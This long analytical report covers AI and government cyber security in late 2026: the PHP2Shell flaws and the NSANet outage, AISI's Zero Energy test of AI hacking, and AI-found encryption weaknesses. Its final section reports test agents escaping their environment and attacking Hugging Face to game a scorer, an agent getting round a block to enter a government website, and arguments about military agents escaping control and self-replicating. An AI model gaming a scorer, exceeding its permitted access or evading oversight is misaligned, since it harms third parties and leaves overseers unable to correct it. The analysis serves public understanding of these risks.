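On 21 October, researchers disclosed two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Both are mistakes in how PHP handles memory. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that they affect versions more than ten years old and that an attacker could use them to read passwords from a server's memory.

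AI's part in the discovery is well documented. People had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. Researchers at the security firm Calif built working attacks in early August 2026, using both AI models and their own expertise. OpenAI and Wiz, a Google-owned security company, later found the flaws independently with AI tools. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers critical flaws in software powering much of the web*, Wiz said one researcher with AI did in a week what would have taken a world-class team months.

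AI's main contribution was to turn partly known weaknesses into working attacks. A flaw that nobody can exploit can wait for the next routine upgrade, but once a working attack exists, everyone who runs the software has to act at about the same time.

The PHP project released its fixes on 21 October, a day early, because identifiers for the flaws had started circulating online. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the first 45 minutes and millions by the next day. The FBI, the NSA and CISA told organisations to patch immediately or take affected systems offline, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by 24 October, but few administrators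 would have wanted to wait with so many attempts under way.

The NSA then had to patch its own systems. Clayton told Fox Business that the patching "caused some of these systems to not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA.

Neither he nor the agency has explained why. One possibility is that NSANet ran programs written for an older version of PHP. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* lists the fixes as new releases of four recent versions, 8.2 to 8.5. An organisation with an older version would have to upgrade to get the fixes, and programs written for an old version often stop working on a new one. A network that has grown piece by piece over decades is likely to contain such programs, but nobody outside the agency knows which versions NSANet used.

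Some details do not fit the official account well. Clayton said on 17 November that the PHP update had come about ten days earlier, around 7 November, but the PHP2Shell fixes were almost four weeks old by then. He may have misremembered, or he may have meant a later release, since the PHP project had announced a related flaw in October that it planned to fix in its next regular update. Matishak wrote on 18 November that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw behind the NSA's patch. Both found PHP2Shell, but if the NSA was patching a different flaw, AI may have had no part in it.

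The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance," not a patch. That doesn't contradict Clayton, because technicians can install an urgent patch during scheduled maintenance. One of Matishak's sources said NSANet had been unstable for weeks, which would fit either a troubled patching effort that began in October or a network that was already failing.

Two unnamed people told Nextgov that Clayton's remarks were generally accurate, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), and CBS, CNN and Matishak each found unnamed sources who agreed. These sources may all have relied on the same internal briefing, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

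### The evidence against a cyberattack

Clayton told the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November that he had a "very high level of confidence" that hackers had not caused NSANet's failure or the other outages that week. His reasons were that the failures had different causes and that investigators had found none of the techniques hackers had used before. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98 percent confident that no adversary was involved (Lonsdorf 2026, *Markwayne Mullin testifies before Congress after series of nationwide tech outages*). FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia testified that there was no indication of malicious activity in any of the incidents.

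The published causes differ. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reports that Microsoft blamed the 12 November failure of its email and office services on a defect it had introduced in July, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14 percent of its capacity already being offline. The next day, a technician installed a new device at an air traffic facility in Arkansas, and the network flooded itself with about 1,000 connection attempts every five seconds, forcing the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop departures nationwide. AI does not appear to have been the cause, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country*. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its problems on 16 November, and Apple blamed an internal update for its problems on 17 November. United Airlines, whose flights were delayed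 on 16 November, had given no cause when NSANet failed.

But these differences are mainly evidence against a coordinated campaign. If somebody had attacked NSANet alone, Microsoft's and the FAA's failures would look the same. The better evidence about NSANet is that it failed during maintenance, that officials can name the software involved, and that nobody has reported signs of an intruder.

Representative Dan Goldman, a New York Democrat, pressed Clayton to confirm that internal upgrades had caused the outage, since the cause had to be either internal or external. Clayton would say only that officials had "no indication" of an external attacker, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*. Intelligence officials often avoid absolute statements, so his wording doesn't necessarily mean he was hiding something, but it is a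 weaker assurance than a report from engineers who had found and reproduced the fault.

The air gap makes an attack less likely. Jennifer Griffin of Fox News said it was "nearly impossible" for a typical cyberattack to affect NSANet, and concluded that either the patch had run into complications or something else was going on. But air gaps have failed before, and a corrupted update could have carried malicious code into NSANet. No report suggests that anyone tampered with this update.

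Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, told the news channel MSNOW that if Chinese hackers had got into NSANet, they would either have destroyed it or stayed so quiet that nobody noticed. A network that only partly works for three days helps neither a saboteur nor a spy. "AI based cyberattacks are happening, but this ain't that," Information Age reported him as saying.

His argument is persuasive for a competent intelligence service, but less so for a clumsy intruder or a badly supervised AI agent, either of which might accidentally crash an old system while trying to stay hidden. Such an accident would probably leave traces, though investigators sometimes find signs of a break-in only weeks later. An attack is therefore unlikely, and a deliberate attempt to disable the network is the least plausible kind.

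All these denials are only about the outages, not the intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and FinCEN that came to light the same month. IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach* notes that no public evidence connects the outages to the breach at the spy agencies. According to Business Today's *CIA and ODNI hit by cyber breach, unclassified data affected*, Clayton declined to discuss the reported attacks on the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

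### Mullin's theory about AI-written code

Mullin suggested another way AI might be responsible. He said an unnamed technology industry expert had told him, "I believe that it's the SI." SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. According to Richman and Worcester, the expert reasoned that an AI program can now write code and repair software by itself, that each repair forces further changes, and that systems built for a slower pace then get overwhelmed.

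According to Clayton, AI sped up the discovery of flaws and the NSA's patching brought the systems down, whereas in Mullin's account AI made the changes itself. If Mullin's expert were right about NSANet, AI would have broken the network directly, though accidentally.

Nobody has offered evidence that AI caused the outage. No official or source has said that an AI wrote or installed the NSA's patch. PHP's maintainers led the work on the October repairs, although Wiz used AI to help test them. A Microsoft executive denied that AI tools had caused that company's outage. The closest thing to support comes from Nextgov's two sources, who said, according to The Vanguard USA, that most of the week's outages appeared linked to efforts to patch vulnerabilities rapidly with AI. This could mean that AI did the patching, or only that AI had found the vulnerabilities.

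AI could conceivably have caused the outage. A former military cyber operator told CNN that AI speeds up software development but also introduces bugs that are hard to predict and sometimes break analysts' tools. However, Mullin's theory about what happened on 17 November is a guess that the minister passed on from one unnamed person.

### An old network that had failed before

An NSA network can fail without AI being involved, as happened in January 2000, when the computer network at the agency's headquarters crashed for about three days. The agency could still intercept communications but could not process them at Fort Meade, so other sites took on some of the work. The NSA found no sign of hackers. Michael Hayden, then its director, called the failure a wake-up call and used it to argue for money to replace neglected equipment.

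Like the 2026 outage, the earlier failure lasted about three days, and the NSA kept collecting intelligence while headquarters staff struggled to do their jobs. A former senior official told CNN that NSANet had gone down during several other upgrades over the decades without making the news. "It wasn't designed, it evolved," the official said, adding that replacing it would take too much money and labour. Another former official told Griffin that the internal email system had not failed once in five years, so a three-day outage was still unusual.

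This history makes ordinary maintenance failure the best explanation of how NSANet broke. Clayton's account explains why the NSA was changing the software that month, which the history does not. Both explanations can be true, since an urgent repair can go wrong in the same way as a routine one.

Urgency also makes mistakes more likely. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told Information Age that technology managers used to test updates extensively, install them at quiet times and warn users beforehand. He thinks they now probably test too little because they are under pressure to release patches as fast as possible. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that detection has become dramatically better but correction has not sped up to match. Neither man claimed to know what the NSA had done.

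The NSA may have had less need to hurry than others did. The millions of attempted attacks in October came over the internet, which does not reach NSANet. The agency still had good reason to fix the flaws, because a disloyal employee or an intruder already inside could have used them. But it might have had time to test the repairs more thoroughly first. Nobody has published what tests it ran.

### Schumer's demand for a red team

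Outsiders cannot resolve these questions because no independent investigator has reported on the outage. Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages.

On 18 November, Democratic Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer asked for an investigation. He urged Trump and Clayton to form a red team of trained intelligence professionals to challenge the view that the outages were "just business as usual" and report to Congress by 1 December. He repeated the demand in a Senate speech, which myMotherLode's *Schumer* reprints. By 5 December there was no public sign that the administration had formed the team or that Congress had received a report.

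Schumer argued that so many failures in a few days were unlikely to be a coincidence. That is a fair reason to investigate but weak evidence of an attack, because large systems fail often and journalists were bound to pay more attention to the next failure after a nationwide grounding of flights.

The government has also lost the body best placed to investigate such failures. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined serious incidents and published its findings, has had no members since the administration dismissed them in January 2025. Even before then, it could not compel anyone to cooperate, and none of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental outage. Each organisation has therefore largely investigated itself, and Hanson found that no federal agency had published a single account covering all the failures.

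### What "caused by AI" can mean here

AI was a cause of the outage only in a limited, indirect sense. If AI tools had not turned PHP's weaknesses into working attacks, the NSA would probably not have been installing this patch in November 2026. Even that depends on Clayton having meant the flaws disclosed in October.

Clayton said that systems around the world had successfully installed the PHP repairs, so NSANet's failure must also have depended on the network's condition and on how the agency handled the repairs. If the NSA had used a newer network or tested the patch for longer, people outside the agency might never have heard of the AI discovery.

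Of the failures between 12 and 17 November, only NSANet's has been specifically and publicly linked to flaws that AI helped find. The evidence does not show that an AI attacked NSANet, wrote the change that broke it, or acted inside it. It also gives no reason to blame AI for the whole week of outages, although some officials' remarks implied that AI was responsible.

A similar failure could easily happen again. On the day NSANet went down, CISA was already urging organisations to patch a critical flaw in Java, another widely used programming language. Researchers said they had found the flaw with AI tools. Krebs and Clayton both expect more outages.

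## How far can current AI get against a defended government network?

In the known cases, hackers mostly reached unclassified systems, and ARTEX worked best against systems that nobody was watching closely. A British government test from December 2026 gives a better idea of what newer AI models can do against a network that specialists have hardened. The models took control of the network every time, but nobody was defending it during the test.

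### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new AI models for dangerous abilities. It tests hacking on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack and defence. AISI spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten the range in every completed run.

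The Zero Energy cyber range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, and a model succeeds by gaining administrator control of the Windows computers on the research side. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. These included a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious activity. AISI planted no route for the attacker to find and told the models only the goal.

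Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. To get past the defences, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

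In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier range, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten, and was the first model to solve a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. In about eight months, the best models went from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to always beating a hardened one.

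OpenAI rated both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. One way to reach that level, as OpenAI defines it, is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported the rating, according to Enter.co's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*.

### The attacker's advantages

AISI's test was easier than a real attack in several ways, not all of them intentional. The simulated network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details.

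Because of that error, Zero Energy is weak evidence about whether an AI could break in from the internet, but better evidence about what it could do once somebody had given it a foothold. AISI plans to test the next version from both starting points. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have had the same extra access and still failed, so that access probably does not explain why the newer models did so much better.

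AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which block most misuse in the public version. When OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to get around the rules, it refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again after a refusal, though OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. Neither the safeguards nor the monitoring would hinder a government that trained its own model, or anyone running an open model on private computers. The NCSC estimates that open models are four to six months behind the best ones, so models as capable as Astra could be free to download during 2027.

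The models may also be more capable than the test showed. AISI treats the results as a minimum, because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. The NCSC also thinks Zero Energy is probably more secure than many real company networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British organisations. But he warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

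### Sulmeyer's three constraints

Most known cyber operations have had only limited, tactical effects, although governments have called cyber weapons strategic for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Michael Sulmeyer, the Pentagon's top cyber policy official under President Biden, attributes this to three difficulties: predicting what an operation will do, working within complicated secrecy rules, and assembling enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. He expects AI to affect all three, but mainly to ease the shortage of experts.

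The evidence supports what he says about experts. A run like GPT-6.2 Astra's costs $168, so an attacker who can buy one can afford hundreds. RAND, the American research institute that published Sulmeyer's paper, also compared AI agents with human hackers, and the title of the resulting paper gives its conclusion: *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

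Some officials overstate the change. ExecutiveGov reports that Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley, who commands the Air Force's cyber forces, said AI agents now compress months or years of preparation into "minutes and seconds". But even the fastest Zero Energy run took hours. Skilled people are also still useful, as they were to the group that worked so hard to prepare its agents before the Taiwan attack.

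AI probably helps much less with the problems secrecy creates for military planning. Governments, unlike criminal gangs, hide their cyber tools even from most of their own military planners, because a tool stops working once the target learns of it. AI cannot give those planners the clearance to know about the tools. It might help indirectly by making tools easier to replace, so that a government loses less when one leaks.

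Prediction is the hardest of the three to judge. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists hard-to-predict effects as a characteristic of cyber conflict. An AI could rehearse an attack on a copy of the target, but someone would first have to know enough about the secret network to build an accurate copy.

Even the people who run military networks find it difficult to predict what a change will do. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton heads both the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command and the agency that runs its networks. In September 2026, he said he would not let defensive AI agents change settings that their operators did not understand, because one change might cut off an infantryman's radio during a fight (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, 2026). He suggested using detailed simulations to forecast such effects. If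 he cannot foresee the effects of a change on a network he runs, a foreign attacker with only a partial map of it will be worse at predicting them.

A gang or a hostile state that only wants to cause trouble may not care which services fail, but this matters a great deal to a government that wants to blind one radar network without also disabling the system its opponent uses to control nuclear weapons.

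### Barriers in a classified network

Zero Energy had no internet connection during the tests, but the models could still see the result of everything they tried. An agent attacking an air-gapped network from outside would not see those results, so it could not learn from its mistakes and would lose much of its advantage over conventional malicious code. An attacker could get around this by placing a small AI model inside the network. Just Security says future attackers could use such "agentic implants" to make decisions on a compromised system without outside instructions. But Astra's results are weak evidence of what a much smaller model could do, and somebody would still have to get it onto the network.

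Dividing a network into compartments creates another barrier, which Zero Energy tested only partly. The models reached a research system that its designers had separated from the rest, but the setup error had already let them bypass some of that separation. AISI is strengthening the isolation in the next version. An intelligence agency may also keep its most sensitive compartments on physically separate networks, so an intruder would need a new way into each.

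Much of the equipment in warning and command systems is old or custom-built, and an AI will have had little public documentation to learn from. This may slow an agent down, but Mythos Preview's success against simulated industrial equipment suggests that unfamiliar machinery is not a reliable defence. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, describes trials on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17 percent for its predecessor. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". There is no public test of an AI against a missile-warning radar or a nuclear command link.

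An attacker might not need to enter the classified network. Andy Grotto and Jim Dempsey of Stanford University studied the control equipment at American military bases and the bases' dependence on outside infrastructure, and they discuss how adversaries could exploit the weaknesses in *The Military’s Operational Technology Cyber Vulnerabilities*, published by Lawfare. An air gap does not protect a command centre from losing electricity or cooling, although important sites have backup power.

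### Three decades of deferred maintenance

By Stanton's account, the Pentagon's networks are much less secure than a list of their barriers would suggest. He said the military understands what it means to keep a tank or an aircraft ready, but has put off maintaining its networks for three decades, to its "potential peril". He thought AI had made these delays more dangerous. Defenders used to be able to fix critical flaws and leave minor ones for later, but an attacker with AI can now combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. He added that the number of previously unknown flaws had grown tenfold.

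Stanton is responsible for these networks, so he knows their condition better than outside critics do. He also has a reason to stress the danger, since he wants commanders to accept more upgrades and the interruptions they cause. He was describing the Pentagon's networks in general and did not say how bad the classified ones are. NSANet's age and its trouble after patching suggest that the classified networks are not well maintained either.

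Isolation makes a classified network hard to enter, but old software makes it easier for an intruder to move around once inside. Isolation may even encourage neglect, because a flaw seems less urgent when nobody can reach it from the internet. AISI left outdated systems and real users' mistakes out of Zero Energy. An agent in an old Pentagon network might therefore find more ways forward than the Astra models did, but it might also be more likely to crash something and give itself away.

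### Staying hidden

The evidence that AI can avoid detection is much weaker than the evidence that it can break in. The models in Zero Energy had no need to hide because no security team was looking for them. Haigh said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable team, and the NCSC expects defenders who respond in time to be able to detect such attacks. Irregular's 22 narrowly defined hacking challenges included evasion, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once.

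Succeeding at least once would not be enough for a spy who has to avoid detection for months, though much depends on how alert the defenders are. CISA's own specialists simulated attacks on two organisations and got very different results because of the security obstacles they met (Geller, 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*). Sperisen and colleagues therefore think tests of AI now need active defenders, although such tests cost more and depend on the defenders' skill.

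AI agents could quickly become stealthier if attackers started training them for it. Just Security suggests that future agents could keep changing how they behave and communicate, which would make them harder to track.

### Causing a lasting outage at a chosen moment

After breaking in, an attacker who wants to blind an opponent during a crisis must keep their access until the right day, know which systems to disable, and stop the defenders from switching to backups or repairing the damage. No public test has measured whether an AI can do this. The Zero Energy runs ended when the models gained control, so the models never had to shut anything down or keep it down.

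NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026 exercise gives some idea of how hard the last part is. Human hackers spent seven days attacking simulated national networks defended by soldiers and civilians. The Irish defenders had to protect a classified network, satellite communications and the energy grid. Attackers disabled the simulated grids of many countries, but one of Ireland's two teams restored its grid in 10 or 15 minutes and the other never lost it, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). AI played little part in the exercise. An AI attacker might attack again faster than a human, but it would still have to beat people who were repairing the damage.

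The closest real case is an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Engadget reports that some of the department's online services were down for days after an AI-powered hack. It is unclear whether the hackers disabled the services or the department switched them off. A benefits website is also much easier to reach than a military command link.

An outage would be most useful in a war if the attacker could choose when it happened. In the Red Kraken exercise, CSIS trained its agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, then set the game in the summer of 2027, with China's forces effectively quarantining Taiwan. But the agent never had to keep its access to a real network until the crisis came. NSANet's failure shows that an important network can stay disrupted for three days, but if the official account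 is right, nobody chose when that failure would happen.

### Encryption

An attacker who could break the encryption on shared cables might not have to enter a classified network. They could read messages they had intercepted, including old ones they had stored. They might also be able to forge the digital signatures that computers use to check that an update or order is genuine.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations will have to replace the affected methods rather than patch them. The companies said the flaws do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not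 name the affected methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them protect classified networks.

The danger does not appear to be immediate. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, but said jointly with other American agencies that the risk was not immediate or widespread. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technical director, said the discovery was new and valid but posed "no immediate danger", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The companies now intend to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, which is several years earlier than planned but would be far too slow if they expected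 an attack within weeks.

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work left to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it by the next day. VandeHei also reports a request for a pause and says it is unclear whether every lab complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. They defended the testing,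 arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If the Americans stop looking, someone else may find the same weakness and keep it secret. Two companies made discoveries separately, which supports her argument, although they may not have found the same weaknesses, and both have stronger models than most of their rivals.

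The argument for a pause is that encryption takes a long time to replace. A company can find a weakness in weeks, while a government may need years to update every radio, satellite link and server that uses the affected method. In that time, a stolen discovery would help an attacker more than it helped the defenders. A pause makes most sense if foreign labs are far behind and the American labs are easy to steal from, but if foreign labs are close, it mainly delays defenders. Continuing the research while keeping the details secret would be a reasonable compromise, but it depends on how well the companies can protect their own networks.

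Replacing the encryption is also risky, because agencies will have to change software throughout old networks under pressure to finish quickly. The NSA recently had trouble with a much smaller change.

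## Could an AI act against an agency without being ordered to?

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got into non-public files on an Australian government health website, though nobody had asked it to break in. No public report describes an AI doing this to an intelligence agency or an armed force. It could happen if an agent left a company's test environment and reached a government network, or if a military hacking agent exceeded its orders. An agency could also lose part of its surveillance without any attack, if the AI it uses to monitor suspects failed or misreported what it found.

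### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In pursuit of a score on the test, agents running on these models left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request and concluded that the agents could already produce the test's answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

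About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

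In this incident, the agents attacked Hugging Face because it seemed to hold something useful for their task. They did not target any government, but an agent could target a government system for the same reason.

Something similar happened in Australia during a much more mundane task. OpenAI's models were answering questions about the country in an internal evaluation, and one agent went to the website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked the agent, it "sought ways around the blockage", Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in remarks quoted in The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website*. Whiteman, Gold and Saltman report in *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* that the agent read non-public files and wrote others into the system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent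 had reached patients' records, and Australia's defence minister called the impact "relatively minor".

This breach took even longer to notice. OpenAI discovered it in August and told Australia on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, so the responsible minister heard about it five days later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without the email. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

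OpenAI could end its tests once it knew what was happening, so neither incident was a loss of control, if that means a situation that is very hard or impossible to reverse. But the ability to stop an agent is of little use to people who don't know it is misbehaving.

The Australian case involved a statistics website that anyone on the internet can reach, so it is weak evidence about classified networks but better evidence about the many unclassified systems that agencies connect to the internet. An agent researching a country's defence spending could meet the same sort of block on a defence ministry's website and try to get around it in the same way.

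### The Morris worm and Conficker

Software disrupted military networks by accident long before AI agents existed. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. It had no instruction to destroy anything. Morris had tried to limit how often it copied itself onto the same machine, but he set the limit badly, and the extra copies slowed computers to a halt. A common estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. The Pentagon tried to protect its unclassified network, MILNET, by cutting its links to the rest of the internet, which caused part of the disruption.

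Conficker, a worm apparently released by criminals to hijack as many computers as possible, infected European military computers in early 2009. The French navy had to isolate its internal network after the worm got in, probably through an infected USB stick. French newspapers reported that some fighter aircraft stayed on the ground because their crews could not download flight plans. Britain's Ministry of Defence found Conficker at air force bases and aboard warships, and the German armed forces also had infected computers. Microsoft had released a patch in October 2008 for the flaw that Conficker exploited.

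Neither program could choose a target or learn from a failed attempt. They did harm because they copied themselves and the military networks shared weaknesses with other networks. An AI agent might do less accidental damage because its makers can tell it which networks to avoid, but it might also do more because it can look for a way past an obstacle that would have stopped Conficker.

### Dubber and Lazar's argument about military agents

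Military AI cyber agents would plan and carry out hacking operations entirely by themselves. An armed force that builds such an agent would want it to do damage, at least to the enemy. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that humans could lose control of one even without superhuman AI. They knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed one.

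Dubber and Lazar first consider whether this is possible. The arms company Lockheed Martin divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from scouting the target to achieving the final aim. Dubber and Lazar found AI tools that could already carry out the first six with little or no help. The last was harder because an agent has to decide for itself what to do inside an unfamiliar network. Someone would also have to combine the separate tools into one reliable system.

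A state might build a military AI agent to coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel and water, so the agent would probably specialise in attacking them. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate by itself if an enemy killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. Fear of falling behind would push states to use their agents before testing them properly.

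The last part of the argument is that a hacking agent could escape human control and copy itself onto computers in many countries. The surviving copies could replace any that defenders removed, and the defenders could never be sure they had found them all. By contrast, a robot tank that nobody controls soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, which limits the harm it can do.

Later evidence, including the intrusion in Taiwan and the Zero Energy test, supports the claim about feasibility.

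The argument about escape is weaker. The most capable models need expensive chips, which most hijacked computers do not have. An agent could split a model across many ordinary machines, but the model would run slowly, and the constant data traffic between machines might give it away. Dubber and Lazar concede these difficulties but expect well-funded states to solve them within a few years. They also note that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time.

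There is now some evidence that AI agents can copy themselves. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* mentions experiments by Anthropic in which agents set up a model on new hardware and spread across a network. The experiments do not show that the copies could survive a determined effort to remove them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. An agent that carried its own model would not depend on OpenAI's computers in this way.

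Another possible objection is that an AI would be too fragile to last long in networks it had never seen, especially with defenders trying to deceive it. Dubber and Lazar reply that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, although neither could adapt to its surroundings. This is good evidence that a crude program can do a lot of harm. But people eventually contained both worms, so they are also evidence against the idea that an escaped agent would be impossible to eradicate.

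Dubber and Lazar are most persuasive about how such an incident could start. OpenAI's agents had to stray far from their assigned tasks before they attacked anyone. A military agent would already have the tools and the order to attack, so it would only have to misjudge where to stop.

### The US Army's plans

The US Army is already looking for agents of this kind. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that Army Cyber Command circulated to possible contractors for a project codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. The agents would navigate an enemy's network, identify targets, and disable or delete them. They would also copy themselves onto other devices and erase themselves when finished.

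Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) quotes a requirement from the project's web page that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". Operators could set conditions in advance for what it should attack and where. The project is at an early stage, and it is not publicly known whether it has produced a working tool. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, including how it would prevent unintended damage.

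The agents are supposed to contact the Army as little as possible, since any message could expose them. On an air-gapped network they might be unable to report at all. But an operator who hears nothing from an agent cannot correct its mistakes or call it back. Self-destruction would reduce the danger that Dubber and Lazar describe, provided it worked in every copy, but it could fail, as did the limit Morris built into his program.

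Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, worries about the networks between the Army and its target. If an enemy had hidden equipment inside an American water utility, he asked, would the agent take down the utility too? William Marcellino, who studies military AI at RAND, said a young marine with a loaded weapon knows enough about the world to sense when not to fire. He thinks current public AI lacks that kind of judgment. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, called such weapons "incredibly dangerous". He founded a group that wants a moratorium on AI development, but Anderson's question is also serious for people who don't want one.

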